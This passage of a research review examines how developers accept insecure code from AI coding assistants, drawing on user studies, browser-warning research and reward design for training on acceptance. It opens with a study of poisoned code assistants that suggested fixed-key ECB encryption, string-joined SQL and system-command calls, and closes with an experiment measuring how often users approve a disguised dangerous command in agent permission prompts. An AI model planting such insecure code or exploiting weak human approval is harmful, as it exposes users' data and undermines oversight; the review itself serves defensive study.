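*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) removed that uncertainty by controlling what the assistant offered. The study examined poisoning, an attack in which someone plants insecure examples in a model's training data so that the model repeats them. The researchers divided 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, into three groups. One group had a tool that generates code from a description, another had a tool that completes code as the developer types, and the third had neither. The researchers had poisoned both tools without telling the participants.

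Each developer wrote three pieces of Python:

| Task | What the poisoned tool suggested |
|---|---|
| Encrypt social security numbers | A fixed key and a weak mode of encryption (ECB), in which equal blocks of text stay recognisably equal |
| Fetch students by their major | A query that joins the major to the SQL, as in the customer search |
| Look up the address of a website | Code for running a system command |

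Developers with the generation tool accepted the poisoned code 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the task. Their finished code was vulnerable 70% to 100% of the time, so on at least one task some developers rejected the suggestion and then wrote a vulnerability themselves. With the completion tool, 30% to 80% of finished code was vulnerable.

This is the most direct evidence here that professionals accept insecure code when an assistant offers it, but it comes from very few people. If the three groups were the same size, each had ten members, and seven acceptances out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%. The tools didn't offer a secure alternative for the same task, so we can't tell from these figures whether the developers would have accepted secure code at a different rate.

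### Newer comparisons

Three papers from 2026 test more recent assistants, mostly with working developers. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 freelancers and assigned them to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. The task was a small Python web application where users register, log in and keep a list of links. Reviewers gave each working program one point for each of five protections it included.

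The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The difference between paid Gemini and no AI has a p-value of 0.025 by itself and 0.065 after a correction for making several comparisons, so Jost and colleagues report no significant difference. The averages also conceal a good deal of variation between types of flaw:

| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
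|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Almost every program, written with or without AI, allowed cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. Both Gemini groups appeared to handle password storage and SQL injection better. Participants estimated they had adopted about 57% of Gemini's suggestions, but the researchers saw only the submitted code and could not check this figure.

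*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* describes an experiment in which 44 professional developers each did one Java task with Copilot, using GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other used Google's version of OAuth, a system that lets an application read someone's data without learning their password. On the OAuth task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 minutes without it.

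None of the solutions reviewed was fully secure, with or without Copilot. No connection checked that the certificate belonged to the server at the other end. Of the 22 developers in each condition, 19 without Copilot and 18 with it allowed, or failed to rule out, outdated versions of the encryption protocol. Because every solution had flaws, the comparison can't show whether Copilot made insecure code more likely. But Copilot did double the number of working OAuth programs, all of which were flawed. A company that rewarded working code, or acceptance by people who had just seen their program run, would have collected about twice as many positive examples of insecure code with Copilot as without it.

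Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, also varied the instructions. They asked 80 freelancers to write the part of a Java application that registers a new user and stores the password. A secure program adds random data (a salt) to each password and stores a hash of the result, a scrambled form that nobody can practically reverse. The researchers told some freelancers to use an AI tool, some to store the password securely, some to do both and some to do neither. They scored the submissions from 0 to 7. They then asked anyone whose program stored readable passwords to store them securely, and allowed another attempt.

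| Instruction (20 people each) | Mean score, first submission | Stored readable passwords at first | Mean score, final submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Store securely | 4.0 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 | 3.9 |

The instruction to store passwords securely made a large and significant difference, but the instruction to use AI did not. Yardim and colleagues report that, among people who received both instructions, those who used AI scored higher than those who didn't. That comparison is weaker because participants chose whether to comply. Six of the seven who ignored the instruction to use AI also submitted readable passwords, so they may have been paying less attention to their instructions.

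In a smaller laboratory study with 21 students, the same researchers recorded the students' screens, so they could see what happened to individual suggestions. One student got several pieces of advice from ChatGPT in a single answer and adopted all of it except the recommendation to use bcrypt, a good password-hashing function. Another student received secure bcrypt code, could not get the library to load, and asked how to hash a password without adding libraries. ChatGPT then produced an unsalted hash, which the student used. An acceptance log would show the second student rejecting a secure suggestion and accepting an insecure one, even though the student had tried to use the secure one.

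### Why the results differ

One comparison experiment found signs of harm and the others mostly found no clear effect, but they tested different assistants under different conditions, so their results conflict less than they appear to in the summaries.

| Experiment | People | Assistant | What participants heard about security | Finished code with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | code-cushman-001 | Instructions centred on completing the functions | At most 10% more critical bugs |
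| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | codex-davinci-002 | The problems were "security-related" | Less secure on four of five tasks |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot | Write secure code | No significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 freelancers | Gemini, free or paid | Pay attention to security | Slightly better, not significant |
| *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | Reviewers would judge security | No significant difference |
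| Yardim and colleagues | 80 freelancers | Any they chose | Half were to store the password securely | No significant effect of telling people to use AI |

The model matters because it produces the suggestions that people accept or reject. Codex often built SQL queries by joining strings, and newer models rarely do. Someone who copies suggestions without looking will therefore write safer queries today than in 2022, without being any more careful. Even the papers from 2026 are behind current products, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Yardim and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2024. Yardim and colleagues argue that developers' habits change more slowly than models do. If so, findings about what people notice will stay accurate for longer than counts of flaws.

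Asare and colleagues suggest that Copilot users did somewhat better on the transactions because harder tasks give an assistant more room to help. People struggling to get anything working may stop thinking about security, while the model's output stays about as safe as on easier tasks. But difficulty also affects which programs get reviewed, because most of these researchers judged security only in code that worked or nearly worked. On the OAuth task, fewer than half the developers without Copilot got that far, and they were probably the stronger ones, so unassisted code looks safer than it would if everyone had finished.

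The evidence is strongest for security instructions, because Yardim and colleagues assigned them at random. Of the 40 freelancers who got no security instruction, 32 stored readable passwords at first, compared with 9 of the 40 who got one. In most of the other experiments, participants knew that security mattered. Everyday users of an assistant usually get no such reminder, so these experiments probably underestimate how much insecure code people accept at work. But a reminder doesn't guarantee secure code, as the OAuth and encryption tasks showed.

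Experience has a less consistent effect. Jost and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in programming experience was associated with about 23% higher odds of passing each security check. Security experience did not measurably help. People who reported some averaged 1.95 points, and people who reported none averaged 2.20. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants with security experience copied much less on the SQL task but not on the signature task. Knowing about SQL injection probably helps people recognise it but doesn't help them recognise a poor source of randomness.

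Finally, most of these experiments were too small to detect moderate effects. With about nine working solutions on each side of the transaction problem, Asare and colleagues needed a true difference of roughly 25 points out of 100 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Their averages differed by 7 points. Jost and colleagues planned their sample for a medium-sized effect but could score only 138 working programs. By the same rough calculation, they had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.65 points between paid Gemini and no AI. They observed a gap of 0.45, so paid Gemini may well have made the code somewhat safer.

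### What developers believed about their code

A company can also ask developers for ratings or survey them. That would help with security only if people could tell when their code was unsafe, and in these experiments they usually couldn't.

The Java tasks show the clearest mismatch between developers' confidence and the security of their code. After each task, the 44 professionals rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. They agreed in 62 of 88 ratings and disagreed in 11, although reviewers found no fully secure solution. Some ratings were for OAuth programs that didn't work, but that hardly explains the confidence. In the study by Jost and colleagues, freelancers' ratings of their own programs' security averaged 5.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, while the reviewers' averages were around 2 out of 5. The two scales measure different things, so the size of the gap means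 little, but a program with three of five common flaws is hard to call secure.

Much of this overconfidence was present without AI, and it is less certain that an assistant adds to it. Perry and colleagues found that it did. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant rated its security at 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without it. People who wrote insecure answers also trusted the assistant more than people who wrote secure ones. In the file-access task, their average trust ratings were 4.0 and 1.5. Later experiments found a smaller effect or none. Gemini users were only slightly more confident than people working alone, and their code was slightly better too. For the Java tasks, fewer Copilot users than people without it admitted that their code was insecure (3 ratings against 8), but the difference was not significant.

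Participants in the experiment by Asare and colleagues were more cautious about security than about correctness. They gave themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness 82% of the time and for security 58% of the time. But a developer can be cautious in general and still not know which line to fix. Yardim and colleagues asked 41 freelancers who had stored passwords in readable form to secure them, and six declined to resubmit. Some thought the passwords were already encrypted, when they had only used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. If an assistant had written that code and asked for a rating, these developers might well have given it a thumbs up.

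### A protocol for measuring acceptance

An experiment that combined the strengths of both designs could measure what a feedback reward depends on. It needn't be complicated:

1. Write two suggestions for each task that pass the same tests and differ only in the flaw. For the customer search, these are the joined query and the parameterised one. If the secure version needs extra lines, such as a permission check, add an insecure version of the same length, so that a dislike of long suggestions doesn't look like a dislike of security.
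2. Choose between the versions at random each time the assistant makes a suggestion. Every developer then sees both kinds, on different tasks.
3. Keep security out of the recruitment notice, the task and the editor. Ask about confidence only after the last task. One of Yardim and colleagues' pilot participants opened the final questionnaire early, read the security questions and started thinking about security. Explain the purpose afterwards, and keep the code out of real products.
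4. Record every suggestion separately, including the version shown, whether the developer accepted it, any later edits, and whether the flaw is still in the finished program.
5. Within each task, subtract the acceptance rate of the insecure version from that of the secure one, and report the uncertainty. Do the same for the versions still present at the end.

The number of suggestions determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. With about 80 secure and 80 insecure suggestions, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in acceptance from 80% for secure code to 60% for insecure code. Detecting the gap in the earlier example, 33% against 30%, would take about 3,800 suggestions of each kind, even if every choice were independent. Few laboratories could collect that many, but a company with a popular assistant could find them in its logs and have reviewers label the code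 afterwards. Because those suggestions would not have been randomly assigned, the company would have to match them by task, length and developer.

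## Finding out why an insecure suggestion was accepted

When a developer accepts the joined query for the customer search, the log records the same event whatever their reason. They may have missed the flaw, trusted the assistant to handle security, judged the flaw unimportant, perhaps because the shop's website was only a demonstration, or planned to repair the query before launch. The reason matters for training because accepting the query reflects a decision about the flaw only in the last two cases.

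Some of the best evidence on these explanations is older than AI assistants. It comes from research on developers who copied code from websites.

### Copying code before AI assistants

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment that they first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*. They gave 54 Android developers, most of them students, four small programming tasks and 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could use only Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Other groups could use only the official Android documentation, only two books, or anything on the web. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to each task, and they did not mention security in the instructions.

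The last two columns below combine the two rates that they reported for the restricted groups.

| Source | Tasks with working code | Secure share of working code | Working and secure, per 100 tasks | Working but insecure, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 51% | 34 | 33 |
| Books | 66% | 73% | 48 | 18 |
| Official documentation | 40% | 86% | 34 | 6 |

The Stack Overflow and documentation groups produced about the same number of secure solutions, and nearly all the extra working code from the Stack Overflow group was insecure. Rewarding working code alone would have favored the Stack Overflow group over the documentation group, 67 to 40, with no gain in security. Each group had only 13 or 14 people, but the differences in security between Stack Overflow and both the documentation and the books were statistically significant.

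The people restricted to documentation or books often understood what they had to do. Some could correctly explain the secure approach, and even sketch it, but could not turn it into working code. Those who could use any source spent time reading the documentation and then, as the deadline approached, often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow. Of the 41 relevant threads that participants opened there, 20 contained working code, and 10 of those had only insecure code. Only three of those 10 included any discussion of the danger.

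Stack Overflow readers also gave feedback by voting for threads they found useful. Threads with code had a median of 12 votes, compared with 2.5 for threads without it. Acar and colleagues found no significant difference in votes between threads with secure code and those with insecure code, though they had too few threads to rule out a difference. Readers clearly valued having example code, but the votes give little evidence that they valued its security.

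In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues looked for such examples in 1.3 million free Android apps. They found security-related snippets that also appear on Stack Overflow in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. These figures depend heavily on one snippet, which accepts any certificate a server presents and so lets an attacker on the network pose as the server. It appeared in about 180,000 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in about 44,000. The researchers could not prove that the developers had taken the code from Stack Overflow, since the developers and the people who posted it there could both have copied it from somewhere else.

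Copying by itself is a poor explanation, as the results for different kinds of code show. For encrypted connections, about 183,000 apps contained an insecure snippet and only 441 contained a secure one. For hash functions, 14 apps contained an insecure snippet and 4,012 contained a secure one. Developers who copied hashing code rarely ended up with insecure code because few of the hashing examples on the site were insecure.

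Warnings from other programmers did not seem to help much. Fischer and colleagues found that developers copied insecure snippets with warning comments more often than those without, and the certificate snippet had such warnings. Popular snippets attract both more copying and more comments, so this doesn't mean that warnings encourage copying. Search engines may also have led people to insecure examples. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure cryptographic code from Stack Overflow reached Google's top results and that people clicked on it more often.

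Copying code can even improve security. In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) asked 40 computer science students to write the registration code for a social network. According to the thesis *Don't Blame Developers!*, they told half the students that the study was about the usability of programming interfaces, and told the other half to store passwords securely. Two of the 20 students without the security instruction attempted secure storage, compared with 14 of the 20 who received it. Every secure solution came from a student who had copied and pasted code, according to The Register (2019).

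That makes sense for password storage, where a programmer has to choose a suitable hash function, add a random salt and repeat the hash enough times. A good example includes all of this, and someone working from memory can easily leave something out. But the students who were trying to be secure also had the most reason to look for an example, so some of the benefit may have come from their effort rather than the copying.

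These experiments suggest that the quality of the available examples matters more than whether people copy them, and that secure advice without a working example often goes unused. An AI assistant gives developers a working example for almost any request, already adapted to their code. This could improve security if the examples are safe. But an assistant usually offers one answer, without the competing answers and objections from other programmers that a Stack Overflow reader could see.

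### Security moves from writing to review

For *From Preventive to Reactive*, researchers interviewed 15 professional developers between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro through a command-line tool. Each developer chose from three tasks: letting users update their profiles, setting up a new server project, or repairing an upload function that sometimes put files in the wrong person's folder. The task descriptions contained no security requirements, but the developers had just spent about half an hour talking about security in their interviews.

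Even so, the researchers report in one passage that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, and in another that 12 of the 14 did not. Either way, most of these developers could discuss security when asked, but left it out of their own request minutes later.

Only two developers caught a security problem that the task description had not pointed out. One saw that the new profile function took the user's ID from the incoming request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The task description itself put the ID in the request. An assistant that follows such a description literally will produce the flaw, and a developer who compares the code with the description will find that they match. The other developer finished the repair and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. It mentioned attacks that flood a server with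 traffic, which the developer had not considered.

The researchers conclude that assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. In the customer search, a developer who writes the query by hand has to decide how to put the surname into it, which is a natural moment to remember SQL injection. A developer who uses an assistant sees a finished query and has to notice that there was a choice about how to insert the surname.

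This is a reasonable interpretation, but the study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show how much thinking has moved. Leaving security until later is also an old habit. In the experiment by Acar and colleagues, participants had to think aloud as they worked, and they never mentioned security in 79% of tasks. Only four people used the words "secure" or "security" in a web search. For most developers, security is a secondary goal. They set out to make the customer search return the right customers, and nobody may have told them that it must also protect the database.

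The interviews in *From Preventive to Reactive* support all four explanations for accepting an insecure suggestion. One developer knew that SQL injection existed but would not have known how to test for it, and so could miss it. Another put working features first, saying, "If the feature isn't working, nothing else matters." A third said of the AI, "It should know about these things better than me." A fourth left security to a later stage, saying, "That's what code review is for."

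Predicting behaviour from such remarks is risky. The developer who put working features first later asked the assistant about remaining security concerns, so in that session putting the feature first only delayed the security check.

### What developers check and why they trust it

The paper also argues that developers trusted routine and security-sensitive code to a similar degree. Its coding sessions support this better than its interviews do. In the interviews, most developers said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive work, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. But in the coding sessions, 12 of the 14 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. One of them said they wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result at their job, so the low stakes of a study may partly explain this.

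Developers in larger surveys also report being warier of AI code than their behaviour might suggest. *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025) surveyed 105 people who write software, about half of them students, hobbyists or other non-professionals. Only a quarter were confident in the security of AI-generated code compared with their own, and 44% said they spent more time on security reviews when they used it. The answers were self-reported in 2024, and some respondents may have wanted to appear careful.

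The same survey may help explain how a careful reviewer could still accept the joined query. Respondents ranked clarity and understandability first among the things that matter for security when reviewing AI code, ahead of the absence of known vulnerabilities. Clear code is easier to check, but only for someone who knows what to look for. The joined query is clear because a reviewer can read it from left to right and see that it searches for a surname. That may be easier than working out what the question mark does in the safe version.

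Developers who use AI seem to spend more of their attention on checking. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 76 participants, most of them recruited in university courses, recorded their screens during a programming task and then labeled what they had been doing. Those with AI focused more on evaluating and verifying results. The researchers put people who rarely used AI in the group without it, so the groups were not random. The tasks also produced visible results, such as a successful database update, so participants could see at once whether their code was correct. The study did not examine security, and a developer could do a lot of this kind of checking without ever testing for SQL injection, for example by typing a quotation mark into a search box.

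Jost and colleagues asked the freelancers in their Gemini experiment why they trusted or distrusted its suggestions. Forty-one said they could judge the suggestions using their own knowledge or other sources. Seventeen trusted the suggestions because they were mostly correct or worked as expected, and 26 became distrustful when suggestions did not work. Others cited Gemini's clear explanations (12 people), its training data (10) or Google's reputation (6). One user of the paid version assumed that it must generate good code because it was paid.

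Developers who see an assistant write working code have good reason to trust the assistant to write more of it. Working code is much weaker evidence of security, since the query built by joining strings and the parameterised query return the same rows for ordinary names. Each success can still increase the developer's general trust in the tool, and that trust may carry over to security.

Checking a suggestion against one's own knowledge is a better method, but it works only if the developer has the relevant knowledge. One freelancer in Jost and colleagues' study said they trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure. The precautions the freelancers reported fit this pattern. Nineteen said they took measures against SQL injection, four against cross-site request forgery and two against cross-site scripting. SQL injection was by far the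 least common of these three flaws in their programs.

This is some of the best evidence that developers miss many flaws. Jost and colleagues had told all the participants to pay attention to security, so those who left out protection against forged requests had no reason to think the client didn't care about it. Many of them protected their databases against SQL injection in the same program. The most likely explanation is that they knew about SQL injection but either had not heard of request forgery or did not recognise where it applied.

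Trust in the tool can make a developer less likely to look for flaws, even ones they would recognise. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites a 2025 experiment in which Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code. Developers often trusted suggestions such as hashing passwords with MD5, an outdated function, and failed to check the output properly. Trust may have kept them from looking for the flaw, or they may not have known that MD5 was unsafe, and it is impossible to tell which from the acceptance alone.

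### Carelessness and reasonable neglect

Accepting insecure suggestions can reflect a judgement about trade-offs rather than carelessness, even when developers themselves call it careless. One developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools," and said they would overlook things and stop reading line by line. But the same developer thought, rightly or wrongly, that the gain in productivity outweighed the loss of security.

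Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research defended this kind of judgement in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), a paper about ordinary computer users. He argued that ignoring security advice is often reasonable, because everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, while attacks harm only a few people. He calculated that if internet users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, their time would be worth about a hundred times the total losses from that kind of fraud.

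The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to check a suggestion for vulnerabilities. Suppose the check takes two minutes, 5% of such suggestions are vulnerable, the check finds half the flaws, and attackers would eventually exploit one flaw in a hundred. If an attack would cost the developer a day of repair work, or 480 minutes, the check saves them on average:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 480 = 0.12 minutes

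The two-minute check saves the developer about seven seconds, so the developer has little personal reason to do it. Now suppose the shop and its customers would also lose 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes, to cancelled cards, support calls and lost sales after an attack. The same check would save them 15 minutes on average, which easily justifies the two minutes. The numbers are invented, but the two results differ for a reason that holds in real software, where the developer makes the effort now and the harm is rare, comes later and falls mostly on other people.

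Developers also differ here from the users Herley had in mind. A user who ignores password advice mainly puts their own account at risk, while a developer who ignores SQL injection puts other people's data at risk, usually without those people knowing. Neglect can therefore be reasonable for the developer but bad for everyone taken together. That is a reason to change the developer's incentives or have somebody else check the code, neither of which scolding the developer would achieve.

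Some experimental evidence fits this account. In one of Acar and colleagues' tasks, participants had to switch an app to an encrypted connection despite a certificate error. Twenty people mentioned security while working on it, but nine of them later gave up because the task was too difficult or would take too long for a study. Elsewhere, one participant said, "I know this is a very bad idea," and pasted the insecure snippet anyway. These people had seen the problem but were put off by the effort of solving it properly.

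The experiments on password storage are harder to interpret, because a single instruction made such a large difference to the students. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the task with freelancers who knew they were in a study. Of the 22 who received the instruction, 15 submitted secure code, compared with 5 of the 21 who did not receive it. The instruction did not make secure storage easier to program or a leaked password less harmful. If the developers had already weighed that effort against that harm and decided against security, a single sentence should not have changed so many results.

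But the sentence may have changed the consequences of leaving out secure storage, since a developer who omits something the client asked for has failed to do the job. The results therefore fit developers who either hadn't thought about security or had reasonably assumed that nobody was paying for it. They fit less well with the idea that most developers are careless by nature, since a careless person would presumably neglect a written requirement too. Six of the 20 students given the instruction did neglect it and made no attempt at secure storage.

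The cost-benefit account most convincingly explains why developers don't inspect every suggestion for every possible flaw. It is much less convincing for a developer who already knows that the joined query is unsafe, because replacing it with a parameterised query takes a few seconds. It also doesn't justify an assistant writing the joined query, since the safe one takes the developer no more effort.

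### A way to diagnose an acceptance

A company can investigate a sample of acceptances in which a reviewer has confirmed a vulnerability. The order of the questions matters because each one gives the developer more information:

1. Collect what the developer did before anyone contacts them. Useful records include how long they looked at the suggestion, whether they ran it and with what input, and whether they left a comment or opened a ticket about a later repair.
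2. Soon after the acceptance, ask what they checked and why they accepted the code. Do not mention security.
3. Show them the code again and ask how somebody could misuse it.
4. Describe the flaw and offer a finished repair. Record whether they take it, and if they decline, ask why.

The second question should not mention security, because people's accounts change when they are asked about it directly. In a study by Acar and colleagues, participants mentioned security in 21% of tasks as they worked, but in interviews afterwards they said they had considered it in 60%. Some may have thought about it silently, but others had probably learned from the question what the researchers wanted to hear.

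| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What a better training signal could do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the flaw | Cannot find it when shown the code again, but takes the repair | Use a security judgement from a reviewer or a tool |
| Trusted the assistant | Can find it when asked, but did not look because the assistant is usually right | Use the same outside judgement, and stop treating the acceptance as a check |
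| Judged it unimportant | Mentions the flaw before anyone points it out, and declines the repair | Take account of where the code will run and who would be harmed |
| Planned to fix it later | Left a note or ticket before the interview | Wait for the repair and train on it as a correction |

Trust is the hardest explanation to establish, because developers can sincerely say they trust the assistant even if that trust didn't affect what they checked. Researchers can test it more directly by giving developers the same code to review and telling a random half that an assistant wrote it and the other half that a new colleague did. If the first group runs fewer tests and finds fewer flaws, trust in the assistant accounts for part of the difference. If both groups miss flaws equally often, a lack of knowledge or attention is a more likely explanation.

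Developers don't always carry out their plans to fix something later, so checking those plans takes a different kind of evidence. In a real product, the company should promptly tell the developer about a confirmed vulnerability, but then it can't observe whether they would have fixed it unprompted. It can instead look at older acceptances and count how many of the flaws that developers had marked for repair were gone three months later.

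Suppose the company investigates 100 accepted joined queries and finds that 55 developers missed the flaw, 25 trusted the assistant, 8 judged the flaw unimportant and 12 planned to fix it later. Judging from older records, about half of such plans probably lead to a repair. A reward based on long-term retention would then pick up about six planned corrections, plus any flaws that reviewers or attackers happened to expose. More acceptance data would not help with the 80 cases in which the developer missed the flaw or trusted the assistant. Those developers never judged the security of the code, so the company needs that judgement from another source.

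Developers who trust the assistant accept the query because they assume that its makers have dealt with security, and the makers then train on the acceptance as a sign that the code was good. Each side relies on a check that the other hasn't made. Training could make this worse if the model's code comes to work more reliably, since developers would then have more reason to accept its suggestions without looking.

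The eight developers who judged the flaw unimportant did express a preference, and some of them may be right. A joined query may do no harm in a script that one person runs once on their own computer. In a public shop, the same choice saves the developer a little effort but puts customers at risk. Even if the company records the developer's preference accurately, a reward based on it includes the effort saved but not the risk to customers.

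## Choosing between warnings, approval prompts and secure defaults

When developers don't judge the security of a suggestion themselves, an assistant can compensate in three ways. For the customer search, it could write the joined query and warn that the surname comes from a public form. It could ask for approval before adding the query to the live site. Or it could follow a secure default and write the parameterised query without comment. Each could keep the customer table safe, but they involve different work for the developer and leave different records for training.

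| Method | What the developer has to do | What the log records | What the record may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Read it, believe it and change the code | A dismissal, an edit or a rejected suggestion | The developer disagreed, didn't read it or took the advice |
| Approval prompt | Stop, work out what the action would do and decide | An approval or a refusal | A considered decision or a habit of clicking "yes" |
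| Secure default | Nothing, unless it gets in the way | An ordinary acceptance | The code did what the developer wanted |

Training on acceptance can penalise effective warnings. A developer who heeds a warning about the joined query will probably reject the query, which gives a reward of −0.25 under the simplified reward for Cursor Tab. If the developer ignores the warning and accepts the query, the reward is 0.75. The assistant can avoid this problem by offering the repaired query along with the warning, so that a developer who heeds the warning can accept the repair.

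### What browser warnings achieved

Web browsers have shown security warnings to far more people than coding assistants have. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used Chrome and Firefox data to measure how people responded to about 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013. People clicked through 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the type of warning. For certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm who runs a site, they clicked through 33% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

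So people heeded most of these warnings. False alarms partly explain the exception, Chrome's certificate warnings. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list that was almost always right, whereas a certificate warning often means only that someone has set up a server badly. But false alarms can't easily explain why people overrode Chrome's certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's, since they affect both browsers.

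The browsers also differed in how many clicks it took to override a warning, three in Firefox and one in Chrome. By default, Firefox remembered the decision and didn't warn about the same certificate on that site again, while Chrome warned on every visit. This affects the percentages even if people behave identically. If ten people see a certificate warning, nine might leave while one continues, both then and on 20 later visits. Firefox would record one click-through in 10 warnings, or 10%, and Chrome would record 21 in 30, or 70%.

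If an assistant warns about the same harmless line every time a developer opens a file, that one person's dismissals can make the warning look widely unpopular in the log. Engineers should therefore count how many different developers and flaws the dismissals involve before using them as a reward signal.

Design also affected whether people heeded warnings. Google later changed Chrome's certificate warning to make leaving the site look like the recommended choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

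Akhawe and Felt also found signs that people paid less attention when warnings were more frequent and that technically skilled people ignored them more often, which is less encouraging for anyone planning to warn developers. They inferred skill from the use of pre-release browser versions, so the evidence on skill is indirect. But some people seem to read a warning before ignoring it, since a fifth of those who overrode Firefox's certificate warning also unticked the option to remember their decision.

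### Habituation and false alarms

Habituation can happen even when every warning is correct. People who see the same message in the same place start to recognise it by its shape and stop reading the words. False alarms give them a better reason to stop, because they have learned that the warning is usually wrong. Showing fewer warnings helps with habituation, while reducing false alarms requires better detection or not showing warnings in doubtful cases.

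A larger share of warnings are false when flaws are rare. For example, a static analyser might flag 90% of vulnerable suggestions and 10% of safe ones. If 50 of every 1,000 suggestions are vulnerable, it produces 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about a third are correct. If the assistant improves until only 10 in 1,000 are vulnerable, the same analyser produces 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so only one in twelve is correct.

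A developer who dismisses every warning from this analyser would be right eleven times out of twelve. Training the assistant on those dismissals could teach it to drop correct warnings along with false ones. This is a problem for a company that has made its model more secure but kept its old warnings.

Research on static analysers suggests that timing matters as well as accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways of using an analyser called Infer. Developers fixed almost none of the possible bugs it listed after running overnight, but about 70% of those it reported in comments on code changes they had just submitted for review. The analysis was the same, but during review the developers still had the code in mind and were expecting comments on it. Developers also often distrust tools that report a vulnerable library without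 showing how somebody could exploit it.

The password experiment by Yardim and colleagues also suggests that a late reminder can work if it is specific. Most of the freelancers who had stored readable passwords submitted a new version when the researchers asked them to secure the passwords. But they received only one request, after submitting their programs, and developers might respond very differently to an assistant that made the same request twenty times a day.

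### Warning developers about an AI suggestion

People can heed a browser warning without any expertise by leaving the site, but to act on a warning about code, a developer has to judge a technical claim and often find a replacement. Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, tested this with 76 freelancers, who wrote code to store passwords under one of four conditions. In three of the conditions, the freelancers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had altered to suggest the outdated hash function MD5.

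The researchers tried security prompts, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and password storage guidelines from OWASP (a software security organisation) and NIST (the US standards agency). They report that these measures improved security awareness. But 32% of the people notified about an insecure recommendation still accepted a weak implementation because they mistakenly thought it was secure, and many of them were confident in their choice.

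Habituation is an unlikely explanation, since the developers did only one task and hadn't spent months dismissing the same message. Their mistaken belief that the code was secure suggests that they lacked knowledge or trusted the assistant. A more prominent warning might not have helped them, but one that came with working bcrypt code would have left them less to judge for themselves.

The experiment can't rank the three interventions with much precision. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 19 people, so a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 45 percentage points. A company choosing between a warning and a guideline would need a larger trial. The company would also need to record what developers submit, because developers who are more aware of security don't always write secure programs.

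The 32% is a problem for training because these developers had received the relevant information. An engineer might reasonably treat an acceptance after a warning as an informed choice and give it more weight than an ordinary acceptance. In this experiment, doing so would have given extra weight to a misunderstanding.

### What people approve

Approval prompts are common in coding agents, which run commands as well as write code. An agent working on a shop's website might ask before installing a package or deleting a table of old orders, so the developer can stop a mistake.

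Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

An approval rate of 97% is consistent with careful reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

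The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They stopped it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

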